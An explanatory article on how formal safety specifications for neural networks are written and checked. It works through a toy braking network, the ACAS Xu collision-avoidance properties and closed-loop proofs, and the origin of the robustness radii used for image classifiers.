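# Where formal specifications for neural network safety properties come from

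## What a formal specification for a neural network is

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input may be the pixels of an image or sensor readings, and the output may be a score for each possible label or a command to a motor. People choose the network's general shape, but a training algorithm sets its internal weights from examples, so no line of code specifies what the network is supposed to do. Formal verification, the field of proving mathematical statements about programs, can still give guarantees about such a function. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) contrasts a proof, which covers every input in a stated region, with a test, which checks only one.

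A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do, which people can use to check the system or to prove that it behaves correctly. A property is one checkable statement within the specification. For a program that sorts a list, the specification follows almost directly from the task. The output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. For a network that brakes a car or labels images, people have to decide which properties matter and then write them as formulas.

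### Preconditions, postconditions and a verifier's answers

Most properties of neural networks share one form, which Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write as

∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

or, in words, "for every input x, if P holds of x, then Q holds of the network's output f(x)". P is the precondition, the set of inputs that the property covers. Q is the postcondition, which must hold of the output for all of them. Both usually consist of simple linear limits, such as "this input lies between 0 and 10". A counterexample is an input that satisfies P and whose output breaks Q.

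A verifier is a program that takes the network and the property and searches for a counterexample. It can prove that none exists, return one, or stop without an answer. In the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual contest for verifiers, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, an unresolved case earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150 points (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

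A very small network is enough to show how this works. Let d be the distance in metres from a car to an obstacle ahead, and let the network output a braking strength

f(d) = max(0, 1 − d/50)

where 1 means full braking and 0 means none. This is a single neuron with the standard "ReLU" activation, which replaces negative values with zero. The engineers want firm braking when an obstacle is near, and they take "firm" to mean an output of at least 0.5. They still have to put a number on "near".

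If the precondition is 0 ≤ d ≤ 10, the property holds, because the output falls as the distance grows and its lowest value in that range is f(10) = 0.8. If the precondition is 0 ≤ d ≤ 30, the property fails, and d = 30 is a counterexample because f(30) = 0.4. Solving 1 − d/50 ≥ 0.5 gives d ≤ 25, so the same network is proved to brake safely with a limit of 24 m and found defective with a limit of 26 m. The verdict also depends on the threshold. If the engineers require 0.7 instead of 0.5, the property holds only for limits up to 15 m. Analysing f cannot show which limit and threshold are right, because that depends on roads, tyres and driving speeds.

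Verifiers fail to reach an answer mostly because the search takes too much computation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that exact verification is NP-complete for the most popular network types and properties. Every known exact method can therefore take exponentially longer as the network grows, so many verifiers begin with a quick, loose estimate of the possible outputs. If the estimate is too loose to prove the property, they split the problem into parts and estimate again. This method is called branch and bound, and Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*.

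Suppose the braking network held three copies of its neuron and computed f(d) + f(d) − f(d). The output would not change, but a verifier that bounds each copy separately ignores the fact that the copies are always equal. For distances from 0 to 20 m, each copy lies between 0.6 and 1, so the verifier's lower bound on the output is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The true minimum is 0.6, but a bound below 0.5 doesn't show whether the property holds. After a split at 10 m, the nearer half has a lower bound of 0.6 and passes, while the farther half has a lower bound of 0.4 and needs another split at 15 m. The last two pieces have lower bounds of 0.6 and 0.5, which completes the proof. If the verifier had run out of time before the second split, it would have reported "unresolved" for a property that is true.

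In practice, verification tools often fail to settle questions that have a definite answer. In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2025, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 cases, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, attempted the same 16 benchmarks and settled 2,437, so it did not return a correct answer for at least 138 of the cases that α,β-CROWN settled.

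### Properties that hold for no good reason

Suppose an engineer swaps the limits by mistake and writes the precondition as "d ≥ 30 and d ≤ 10", which no distance satisfies. The property then holds even if the postcondition is absurd, say f(d) ≥ 2 when the output never exceeds 1 for any real distance. It holds because logicians define "P implies Q" as "P is false or Q is true", a definition that Bollig (2026) uses in *Verification of Neural Networks*, and here P is false for every input. A property that holds only because no input satisfies its precondition is usually called vacuous.

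By default, a verifier does not report that a precondition is empty. In VNN-COMP, each query describes a counterexample, and the property counts as proved when nothing fits that description. Nothing can satisfy an empty precondition, so the verifier returns "proved", usually very quickly. A user can catch this with little extra computation by first using the verifier to search for any input that satisfies the precondition P alone.

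Other worthless properties pass that check. "For d between −5 and −1, brake at 0.5 or more" is true and covers many inputs, but no obstacle is at a negative distance. "For d between 0 and 30, the output is at least 0" is true of any network whose last operation is max(0, ·). A network that always brakes fully, even on an empty road, satisfies every sensible version of the braking property above.

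### The kinds of property that researchers have written

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) surveys the properties that researchers had stated or implied when they designed, attacked or verified networks. It groups these properties by meaning and notes that the groups overlap.

| Kind of property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System-level | The whole system around the network meets its goal | A car keeps a minimum distance from obstacles |
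| Robustness | Small changes to an input do not change the output much | An image keeps its label after slight changes to its pixels |
| Input-output relation | Inputs within P give outputs within Q | The braking property |
| Semantic invariance | Inputs with the same meaning give the same output | Shifting a car within a picture does not hide it from the detector |
| Monotonicity | A better input never gives a worse output | A higher income, all else equal, never turns a loan approval into a refusal |
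| Fairness | Sensitive attributes do not influence the decision | The chance of approval does not depend on a protected attribute |
| Distributional assumption | Inputs come from a stated distribution | Images in use resemble the training images |
| Coverage | A test suite exercises stated parts of the network | The tests activate particular neurons |
| Temporal | Behaviour over time follows a rule | A value that crosses a limit soon falls back below it |
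| Learning algorithm | The training procedure itself is correct | A proof assistant exposes errors in training software |

Specifications also differ in how much evidence a violation takes. A single distance at which the network brakes too weakly is enough to refute the braking property. Refuting monotonicity requires comparing outputs at two distances to show that the network brakes less for the nearer obstacle. Seshia and colleagues use the established term "hyperproperty" for requirements that nobody can check on one run at a time, and they include monotonicity, fairness and robustness over all inputs. Monotonicity is attractive for the braking network because "a nearer obstacle never gets weaker braking" needs no limit such as 25 m, but a network that never brakes also satisfies it.

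The available tools also shape which properties people write. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the common language for verification queries, allows only one network with one input and one output, as Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. To compare two runs, users had to merge copies of the network into a larger one first. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) links the language's limits to its origin in a field that concentrated on local robustness, the property that a predicted class stays the same for all inputs close to a given one.

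### Why perception resists specification

Seshia and colleagues write that formally specifying a task that imitates human perception is "very hard, if not impossible". Bollig illustrates why with an animal classifier. A correct classifier recognises a dog as a dog, but a formal property would have to define, in terms of pixel values, which pictures show a dog. Nobody knows how to write that definition, and with one, the network would probably be unnecessary.

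Their proposal is to specify the system around the network instead. They take an automatic emergency brake, in which a network detects obstacles in camera images and a controller acts on the detections, and write

G [ car moving ⇒ dist(car, obstacle) > Δ ]

where G means "at all times" and Δ is a minimum safe distance. The formula never mentions pixels. It is a closed-loop property, a statement about the whole system as it acts over time, whereas the braking property is an open-loop one, about a single output of the network.

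Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) can slow by at most 8 m/s², so it needs at least 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. If it first detects an obstacle at 25 m, the braking network outputs 0.5, so the car slows at half the maximum rate and hits the obstacle, even though the open-loop property with a limit of 25 m holds throughout.

The system-level formula catches this crash, but proving it requires a model of the car, the road and everything that might appear on it, and the proof holds only as far as that model is accurate. Engineers must also decide what counts as an obstacle, which brings back some of the perception problem. The formula also doesn't specify which outputs the network must give for which images. Seshia and colleagues have derived limits on the network's inputs from system-level requirements, but they describe these as guidance on where to look for counterexamples, not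 as a specification for the network. They also propose defining robustness over scenes instead of pixels, so that similar arrangements of cars and pedestrians must give similar outputs, but they call the first results very preliminary.

### Exploration and verification

Engineers usually arrive at a property after looking at how a network behaves. They run it on test cases, plot its outputs, or use attacks that search for inputs with bad results. This exploration finds failures and suggests properties worth stating. Verification starts from a fixed property and determines whether it holds for every input the property covers.

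Sampling inputs without finding a failure is exploration rather than proof, however many samples there are. One VNN-COMP entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs, refines the most extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", meaning they can be wrong. The organisers counted 55 results from the tool that were incorrect or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. When they accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of one millionth, the count rose by 382 to 437, and the number of its accepted "proved" answers fell by the same amount.

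Test results used to write a property can't also serve as independent evidence for it. Suppose an engineer tries the braking network at 5, 12 and 20 m, sees outputs of 0.9, 0.76 and 0.6, and writes the property "at least 0.5 up to 20 m". Those results agree with the property because the engineer wrote it to fit them, so citing them as support counts the same evidence twice. A proof avoids this problem because it covers every distance in the range, wherever the idea for the property came from. But the proof establishes only that the network satisfies the formula. Evidence that the formula describes safe braking has to come from cases that weren't used to write it. Similarly, Seshia and colleagues recommend feeding counterexamples back into training, but once the network has trained on them, they no longer test it independently.

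This happens in the contest's own benchmarks. For a benchmark on electric power networks, the proposers set both the size of the input changes and the permitted violation by testing whether a standard attack could easily find a failure, so the network's survival of that attack adds no information. For a benchmark on image transformers, the proposers removed most of the images on which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the remaining set may fail to expose verifiers that give false proofs. SoundnessBench, built to expose such verifiers, contains planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find, so a verifier that reports "proved" on those instances probably has a bug.

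### From harm to formula

A specification begins with a harm, such as a car striking a pedestrian. People derive a requirement from the harm, in this case that the car must brake firmly when someone is close ahead. They then pick quantities the system can observe, here the measured distance and the braking output, and write a formula over them. Meaning can be lost at each step.

The requirement to brake firmly leaves out the driver behind, who may crash into a car that stops for no reason. Using distance as the only observable quantity leaves out speed, and therefore the crash at 20 m/s. It also replaces the real distance with a sensor reading, so the property does not cover a pedestrian whom the sensor misses. The last step replaces "close" with 25 m and "firmly" with 0.5.

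Writing a property as a formula can change its meaning. VNN-LIB queries describe counterexamples, so the author has to negate the property by hand. For distances from 30 to 40 m, the braking network outputs between 0.2 and 0.4, which violates the requirement of at least 0.5 everywhere in that range. If the author forgets the negation, the verifier searches for an output of at least 0.5, finds none, and reports the property as proved. Roy and colleagues add that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formally defined syntax or meaning, and that verifiers came to accept incompatible variants of it.

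According to Cordeiro and colleagues, a complete argument that a program containing a neural network is safe needs three proofs: that the network satisfies its own property, that any network with this property solves the real-world task once software has converted objects into numbers and back, and that any component that solves the task makes the whole program safe. A neural network verifier provides only the first. Converting objects into numbers can also distort the property. If a yes-or-no input becomes 0 or 1, the exact precondition is "x = 0 or x = 1", but an "or" makes verification much slower, so people usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. The property then also covers values such as 0.005 and 0.97, which correspond to neither answer, and a counterexample at one of those values describes a situation that cannot occur.

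Finally, the network in the proof can differ from the deployed one, because many verifiers calculate with exact real numbers while the deployed software rounds. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work that searches for inputs where rounding breaks a property that was proved over the real numbers. At VNN-COMP 2025, the organisers encountered a counterexample that violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another.

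## Ten properties for an aircraft collision-avoidance network

The best-known properties for a network meant for practical use were written for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system under development for unmanned aircraft. It advises a remote pilot which way to turn when another aircraft comes too near. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties for a set of neural networks built as an early prototype of the system, and the list became a popular benchmark for verifiers. The properties describe what engineers expected of single outputs. Later work found that networks can satisfy most of them and still steer an aircraft into a near collision.

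### From a lookup table to 45 networks

The developers of ACAS X, the family to which ACAS Xu belongs, computed its rules rather than writing them by hand. They treated an encounter between two aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty, with penalties for near collisions and needless alerts, and produced a lookup table that scores every possible advisory in a very large number of situations. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, reports that the table originally needed hundreds of gigabytes, and that engineers reduced it to about 2 GB by removing values in areas where the scores hardly varied. That may still be too much for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained neural networks that reproduce the scores in less than 3 MB.

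Engineers call the aircraft that carries the system the ownship and the other one the intruder. Seven quantities describe an encounter:

- ρ, the distance between the two aircraft, in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, in radians, with positive angles to the left
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's heading
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds, in feet per second
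- τ, the time in seconds until the aircraft lose their vertical separation
- a_prev, the previous advisory

The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" (COC), meaning no turn is needed; weak left and weak right, which are turns at 1.5 degrees per second; and strong left and strong right, which are turns at 3 degrees per second. Each network returns a score for each advisory, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ between 0 and 100 seconds. The other five quantities are the inputs to each network. N1,7, for instance, is the network for the first previous advisory (COC) and the seventh value of τ (60 seconds). Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers.

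### Expectations written as formulas

Katz and colleagues illustrate their properties with a picture of a head-on encounter seen from above, in which each pixel's colour shows the best advisory for an intruder at that spot. The colours form regions, and the researchers expected the advisory to stay consistent within each one. But the picture came from a finite sample of points, and a wrong advisory could lie between them. The researchers therefore wrote properties to express their expectations that the system gives no unnecessary turning advisories, that the alerting regions are uniform, and that strong turns do not appear when the loss of vertical separation is far off.

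Property φ3 concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching. With y for the score of an advisory, and W, S, L and R for weak, strong, left and right, it reads

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960
⇒ y_COC > min(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR)

so the network has to advise some turn. Property φ2 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the ownship:

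ρ ≥ 55947.691, v_own ≥ 1145, v_int ≤ 60
⇒ y_COC < max(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR)

Here "clear of conflict" need not be the best advisory, but it must not be the worst.

The paper does not explain where these numbers come from. The speed limits in φ2 mark off exactly the fastest 5% of the ownship's training range (100 to 1,200 ft/s) and the slowest 5% of the intruder's (0 to 1,200 ft/s). The distance, stated to a thousandth of a foot, also looks like a round number converted from the rescaled values the networks take as input. If so, φ2's definitions of "distant" and "slow" come from the data format rather than from how aircraft fly.

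### What the verifier found

Katz and colleagues built a verifier, also called Reluplex, to check the properties. It extends simplex, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. ReLU neurons don't fit into such a system because each has two modes, passing its input on or returning zero. Trying every combination of modes for 300 neurons would produce up to 2^300 separate problems. Reluplex instead lets a neuron's output temporarily be wrong for its input and repairs these mismatches as it searches. It splits the problem into a neuron's two modes only after repairing that neuron five times. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the modes of all the others.

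Apart from some robustness tests at single points, the results were these:

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the COC score is at most 1500 | 45 | Proof for 41, timeout for 4 |
| φ2 | Same situation: COC is not the worst advisory | 36 | Proof for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| φ3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching: COC is not the best advisory | 42 | Proof for all |
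| φ4 | Intruder directly ahead, flying away but slower: COC is not the best advisory | 42 | Proof for all |
| φ5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proof |
| φ6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: COC | 1 | Proof |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: COC or weak left | 1 | Counterexample |
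| φ9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Proof |
| φ10 | Far-away intruder: COC | 1 | Proof |

The properties vary widely in how much of the input range they cover. φ7 spans the whole input range of its network, and Reluplex ran out of time on it. φ3, which Reluplex proved for every network tested, covers about one forty-millionth of that range by volume. Reluplex calculates with rounded floating-point numbers, and the researchers say their safeguards against accumulated error increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee them.

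### Two violations and two decisions

Nobody repaired the networks in response to the 35 violations of φ2. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they can advise a turn even for a far-away intruder if the last advisory was also a turn. On this account, the counterexamples showed that the expectation behind φ2 was wrong.

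The explanation fits the choice of networks, because φ2 covers only the 36 whose previous advisory was a turn. It fits the formula less well, because a bias towards repetition explains why "clear of conflict" doesn't come first, while φ2 only forbids it from coming last, behind turns in both directions. The bias also has limits, since Reluplex proved that the φ10 network, which is used after a strong left turn, returns to "clear of conflict" throughout a region of distant intruders. Perhaps the five scores are nearly equal in the situations that φ2 describes, so that their order matters little, but the paper does not report this.

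φ1 was no help in finding the problem, although it has the same precondition as φ2. Reluplex proved φ1 for all but four networks, so at least 31 of the 35 networks that violate φ2 satisfy φ1. For some inputs to these networks, "clear of conflict" is the worst of the five advisories and its score still lies below the limit of 1500. The limit applies to one score, while the advisory depends on how all five compare.

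The researchers did not publish a corrected version of φ2. Anyone who checks these networks against the original formula should get the same 35 violations, and has to read the paper to learn that they do not count as faults. But a version of φ2 relaxed to fit these networks would not have been independent evidence that they are safe.

φ8 went the other way. It applies to N2,9, where the previous advisory was a weak left turn and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for another 100 seconds. The network should either continue the weak left turn or output "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which it did neither, and there the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown such a discrepancy, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining.

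Reluplex returned the same kind of answer for both properties. To tell whether the property or the network was wrong, the researchers needed the lookup table and their knowledge of how the system was meant to behave. Checking against the table has limits, however, because a network that copies a bad entry will match it.

### The three networks that φ3 and φ4 leave out

The appendix to *Reluplex* states, without giving a reason, that φ3 and φ4 apply to all networks except N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9. Vincent and Schwager (2020), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, later checked φ3 on N1,7 and N1,8 with their own verifier and found each "unsafe" in 0.01 seconds. They list the same result for Reluplex and two other methods. Their results do not include N1,9 or φ4.

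"Unsafe" may be the wrong word for the three networks. They apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for another 60, 80 or 100 seconds. At the speeds in φ3, the aircraft pass each other within about a second, long before they could be at the same altitude, so no turn is needed and "clear of conflict" looks like the right advisory. For the same three values of τ, the twelve networks whose previous advisory was a turn all satisfy φ3, which fits the networks' bias towards repeating the previous advisory.

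If this reading is correct, φ3 lacks a condition about vertical separation, and the researchers made up for it by choosing which networks to test. It is unclear whether they excluded the three networks beforehand or only after seeing them fail. Someone who applied the formula to all 45 networks would report a danger that probably doesn't exist.

### From single outputs to whole encounters

All ten are open-loop properties, so each constrains one output at one moment. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call them "only sanity checks" that do not guarantee safety over time. Both co-wrote *Reluplex*.

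By the standard definition, a near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically. Some of the ten properties apply too late to prevent one. Two aircraft that meet the precondition of φ3 approach each other at more than 1,900 ft/s. If they start 1,800 ft apart, they are within 500 ft after about 0.7 seconds, and a strong turn changes the heading by only two degrees in that time. If they are also at equal altitude, no advisory can prevent the near collision. φ5 applies to aircraft that are 250 to 400 ft apart and have already lost their vertical separation, so every situation it covers already counts as a near mid-air collision.

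Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove instead the closed-loop property that no encounter beginning outside the system's range ends in a near mid-air collision. They assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory immediately and exactly, constant speeds for both aircraft, and an intruder that flies straight. A real system would face much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

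Their method works backwards from the collision.

1. They round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network runs. The rounded system, which they call quantized, has a finite number of possible inputs, so they can run the network on each one and do not have to analyse its neurons.
2. They collect all states that count as near mid-air collisions and divide them into small groups, 1,267,200 in the first attempt.
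3. For each group they calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They then run the networks on those earlier states and keep only the ones that produce the advisory leading to the collision.
4. They repeat this until no earlier state is left, which means that the collision cannot happen, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, which means that an ordinary encounter leads to it.
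5. They replay any such encounter on the original system without rounding. If the aircraft stay clear of each other there, they make the grid finer and try again.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the aircraft also collided when Bak and Tran replayed the encounter with the original networks. In one case, a slow ownship receives a turn advisory as soon as the intruder comes into range but cannot get out of the way in time. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve this. They are more worried by a second case, in which the intruder approaches from behind and the ownship is already moving out of the intruder's path when the system commands a turn that brings it back in front.

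That second case also exposes a weakness in how developers usually judge such systems. They simulate many encounters with and without the system and compare the number of near collisions. A system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it.

A third case, 159 seconds long, probably stems from how the inputs represent angles. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship and its direction θ jumps from −π to π. The aircraft have hardly moved relative to each other, but one input has changed by its entire range. The same convention leaves a gap in what φ3 covers. An intruder that flies exactly towards the ownship has ψ = π, or about 3.14. If its course deviates by one degree to one side, ψ is about 3.12 and φ3 applies, but the same deviation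 to the other side makes ψ about −3.12, which fails the condition ψ ≥ 3.10.

### Where the proof succeeded

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with fast ownships only. They proved the quantized system safe for ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof failed between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, and they found a collision in the original system at 964.1 ft/s.

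The proof covers aircraft flying at roughly 1,100 km/h or more. It applies only to the quantized system, and the researchers warn that the original networks could still be unsafe in that range. The analysis checks the aircraft once a second, so it does not rule out a near collision between checks.

Of the original ten properties, Katz and colleagues tested only φ1 through φ4 on more than one network, and all four require an ownship speed of at least 980 ft/s. The quantized system was safe in almost the same speed range. Its collisions occur mostly at lower speeds, where the list contains only properties tested on a single network, for small regions or for specific previous advisories.

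Random testing would have found some of these collisions, but not the most surprising ones. Bak and Tran's simulations averaged about 17 collisions per 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude, the number of encounters an earlier evaluation had used. With changing altitude, the average was 0.07, or roughly one collision in 21 million encounters. In 150 million simulations with changing altitude, no colliding ownship flew faster than 343 ft/s, whereas the backward search had found the collision at 964.1 ft/s.

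### Properties derived from how aircraft move

A property of single outputs can guarantee safety over time if it is derived from the motion of the aircraft. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) derives such a property for VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system that tells a pilot to climb or descend. VerticalCAS is loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large manned aircraft, and no aircraft will fly with it.

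Suppose the ownship has a vertical speed v and receives an advisory to reach a vertical speed w, with acceleration a. Its change in height after t seconds is

h(t) = v·t + a·t²/2, as long as t < (w − v)/a
h(t) = w·t − (w − v)²/(2a), from then on

An aircraft sinking at 30 ft/s that is advised to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s) accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, about 8 ft/s². It sinks another 56 ft before it starts to rise. An intruder 120 ft below the aircraft's starting height would then be only 64 ft away vertically, so the advisory is unsafe if the intruder passes when the aircraft is at its lowest point. The formula therefore gives, for each advisory, the region in which an intruder would be in danger.

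This is too pessimistic, because the system can change its advisory a second later. The researchers therefore use "safeable" regions. One of them, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, had developed these earlier with other colleagues to check the lookup table. An advisory is safeable if the ownship can follow it until the next update and still avoid the intruder, either by keeping the same advisory or by switching to the strongest available correction. The property requires that the network never give an unsafeable advisory when a safeable one exists. If an encounter starts in a safeable state and the property always holds, each step leads to another safeable state and the aircraft never collide.

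Julian and colleagues made the curved regions usable for Reluplex by replacing the edges with conservative straight-line approximations and cutting the regions into slices. Of the resulting 42,032 queries, 3,957 (about 9%) returned a counterexample. Some counterexamples revealed real faults, such as a "clear of conflict" advisory when a collision was imminent.

Many other violations came from the property itself. In some situations, the region where climbing is unsafeable touches the region where descending is unsafeable at a single point. To satisfy the property, the network has to switch from one advisory to the other at exactly that point. A trained approximation will always be slightly off, so no realistic network can pass. The researchers proposed checking only situations in which at least two advisories are safeable, but they left open whether this weaker property still guarantees safety.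 They could excuse the φ2 violations by pointing to intended behaviour, but here the safety argument depends on the strict property.

Julian and Kochenderfer avoided the problem by following the aircraft directly. They divided the possible situations into small cells, used a verifier to find every advisory the network could give in each cell, and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next. They repeated this until they found no new reachable cells. With this method, they proved that VerticalCAS avoids a level-flying intruder, even if the pilot's acceleration differs from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s².

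Adding a three-second delay before the pilot responds made the proof fail, because the network could repeatedly reverse its advisory while the pilot was still following an older one. A rule against repeated reversals restored safety.

They also proved that HorizontalCAS, a similar stand-in for ACAS Xu, is safe when the ownship flies at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s. This proof had less margin and failed when the turn rates could vary slightly. The researchers proved safety for small variations by training new networks on a table with a lower penalty for alerts. These networks keep the aircraft further apart but alert more often. The closed-loop property does not penalise the extra alerts, although avoiding unnecessary turns was the first of the three expectations behind φ1 to φ10.

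Manzanas Lopez and colleagues wrote a second list of ten properties, all closed-loop, for the ACAS Xu prototype itself. In each, two aircraft are on a collision course at the same altitude, with fixed speeds and headings, and the ownship's starting position can vary by up to 5,000 ft in either direction along one axis and 200 ft along the other. In nine of the ten, the aircraft fly in roughly the same direction, because air traffic rules normally keep opposing traffic at different altitudes. Two verification tools proved that the ownship stays clear in all ten cases.

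This is consistent with the collisions that Bak and Tran found in the same networks, because the new properties cover ten small areas, with no claim of complete coverage. In one area, an intruder flying at 900 ft/s comes up directly behind an ownship flying at 462.6 ft/s, and the ownship turns out of its way. In the tail chase that worried Bak and Tran, the ownship starts to one side of the intruder's path, and the system turns it back into danger.

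## How the robustness radius for image classifiers was chosen

The ACAS Xu engineers could write properties about distances and speeds because their networks take those quantities as inputs. An image classifier takes pixel values, and nobody knows how to define a dog in pixels. Researchers therefore start from a picture that someone has labelled and require the network to give the same answer when the picture changes slightly. This property, called local robustness, needs a numerical limit on how much the picture may change. The customary limits became 0.3 for handwritten digits and 8/255 for small colour photographs. The influential paper that used both does not explain either value in its main text.

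### A box around one picture

Katz and colleagues call a network locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every x' with

‖x − x'‖∞ ≤ δ

The bars with the ∞ sign stand for the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single input. Most other work writes ε for the radius. If three pixels change from 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90 to 0.22, 0.47 and 0.90, the distance is 0.03, because the middle pixel changed the most. Changing all three pixels by 0.03 would give the same distance. Each pixel can therefore change by up to the radius regardless of the others, so the images the property covers form a box around the original.

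A box suits verifiers because it consists of two limits per pixel. The pictures in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so a query needs 1,568 limits. It also needs a description of a counterexample, which at VNN-COMP means that the network chooses any other class. Cordeiro and colleagues estimate that such a query takes a couple of thousand lines, although the formula fits on one line.

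Robustness can be defined as keeping the predicted label the same, or as limiting how far the network's output scores may move. These definitions can give different results. If the scores for "cat" and "dog" go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the label changes even though the scores have hardly moved. If they go from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.60 and 0.40, the label stays the same even though the scores have moved a long way. Neither definition requires the original label to be correct.

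### A classifier with a radius of 0.03

For a linear classifier, anyone can work out the radius by hand. Suppose the classifier computes

s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is not. One picture of a cat has a score of 0.6, and the absolute values of the weights sum to 20. To reduce the score as much as possible, an attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. Each pixel then takes away ε times the size of its weight, so the score falls by 20ε. It reaches zero at ε = 0.6/20 = 0.03.

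Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which is why radii for photographs are often fractions of 255. The classifier passes at 7/255 because a change of that size lowers the score by at most 0.549, but it fails at 8/255 because the score can then drop by 0.627. Probably no one could tell by looking which of the two pictures had been changed more.

The calculation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which used it to explain why tiny changes can fool a classifier. Each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. If the weights in the example are spread evenly over these inputs, changing one input by 8/255 moves the score by only 0.0002. The attack works because all 3,072 changes move the score in the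 same direction.

Random changes mostly cancel out. If each input moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.011, so a tester who sampled such pictures would almost never see the failure. Goodfellow and colleagues found that random changes also helped little in training. A network trained on randomly altered digits still misclassified at least 86% of deliberately altered ones, compared with 89.4% for a network without such training.

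### Where 0.3 and 8/255 came from

Goodfellow and colleagues also gave an explicit argument for choosing a radius. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so there is no good reason for a classifier to react to changes below that size. This argument ties ε to the precision of the camera or file format, and it supports no radius above 1/255. Their example with a large photograph classifier used a radius of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of the image after the network's own rescaling.

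For MNIST, the paper uses a radius of 0.25 and gives a different reason in a footnote. According to the footnote, nearly all the pixels are either "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should tolerate variation within a range of width 0.5, and people can easily read images with that much variation. The paper does not describe a test with readers. For CIFAR-10, it uses a radius of 0.1 on images rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, and gives no reason. This radius is not directly comparable with 8/255 because the scale is different.

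These radii set the strength of an attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the radius part of what a network has to achieve. They search for network weights θ that minimise

E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all δ in S

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, L a measure of the network's error, and S the set of permitted changes. The inner maximum is the error under the most damaging permitted change to each picture, and E averages these errors over all pictures. S is supposed to capture "perceptual similarity". Mądry and colleagues chose the maximum-norm box for S because recent work had studied that box as a natural choice, and they left better notions of similarity to future research.

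"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" sets ε to 0.3 for MNIST, slightly larger than Goodfellow's 0.25, and to 8 brightness steps for CIFAR-10, eight times what the precision argument supports. After training, the MNIST network labelled 98.8% of the unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. The CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under attack. The figures under attack cover only the attacks tested, so the share of images labelled correctly under every permitted change could be lower.

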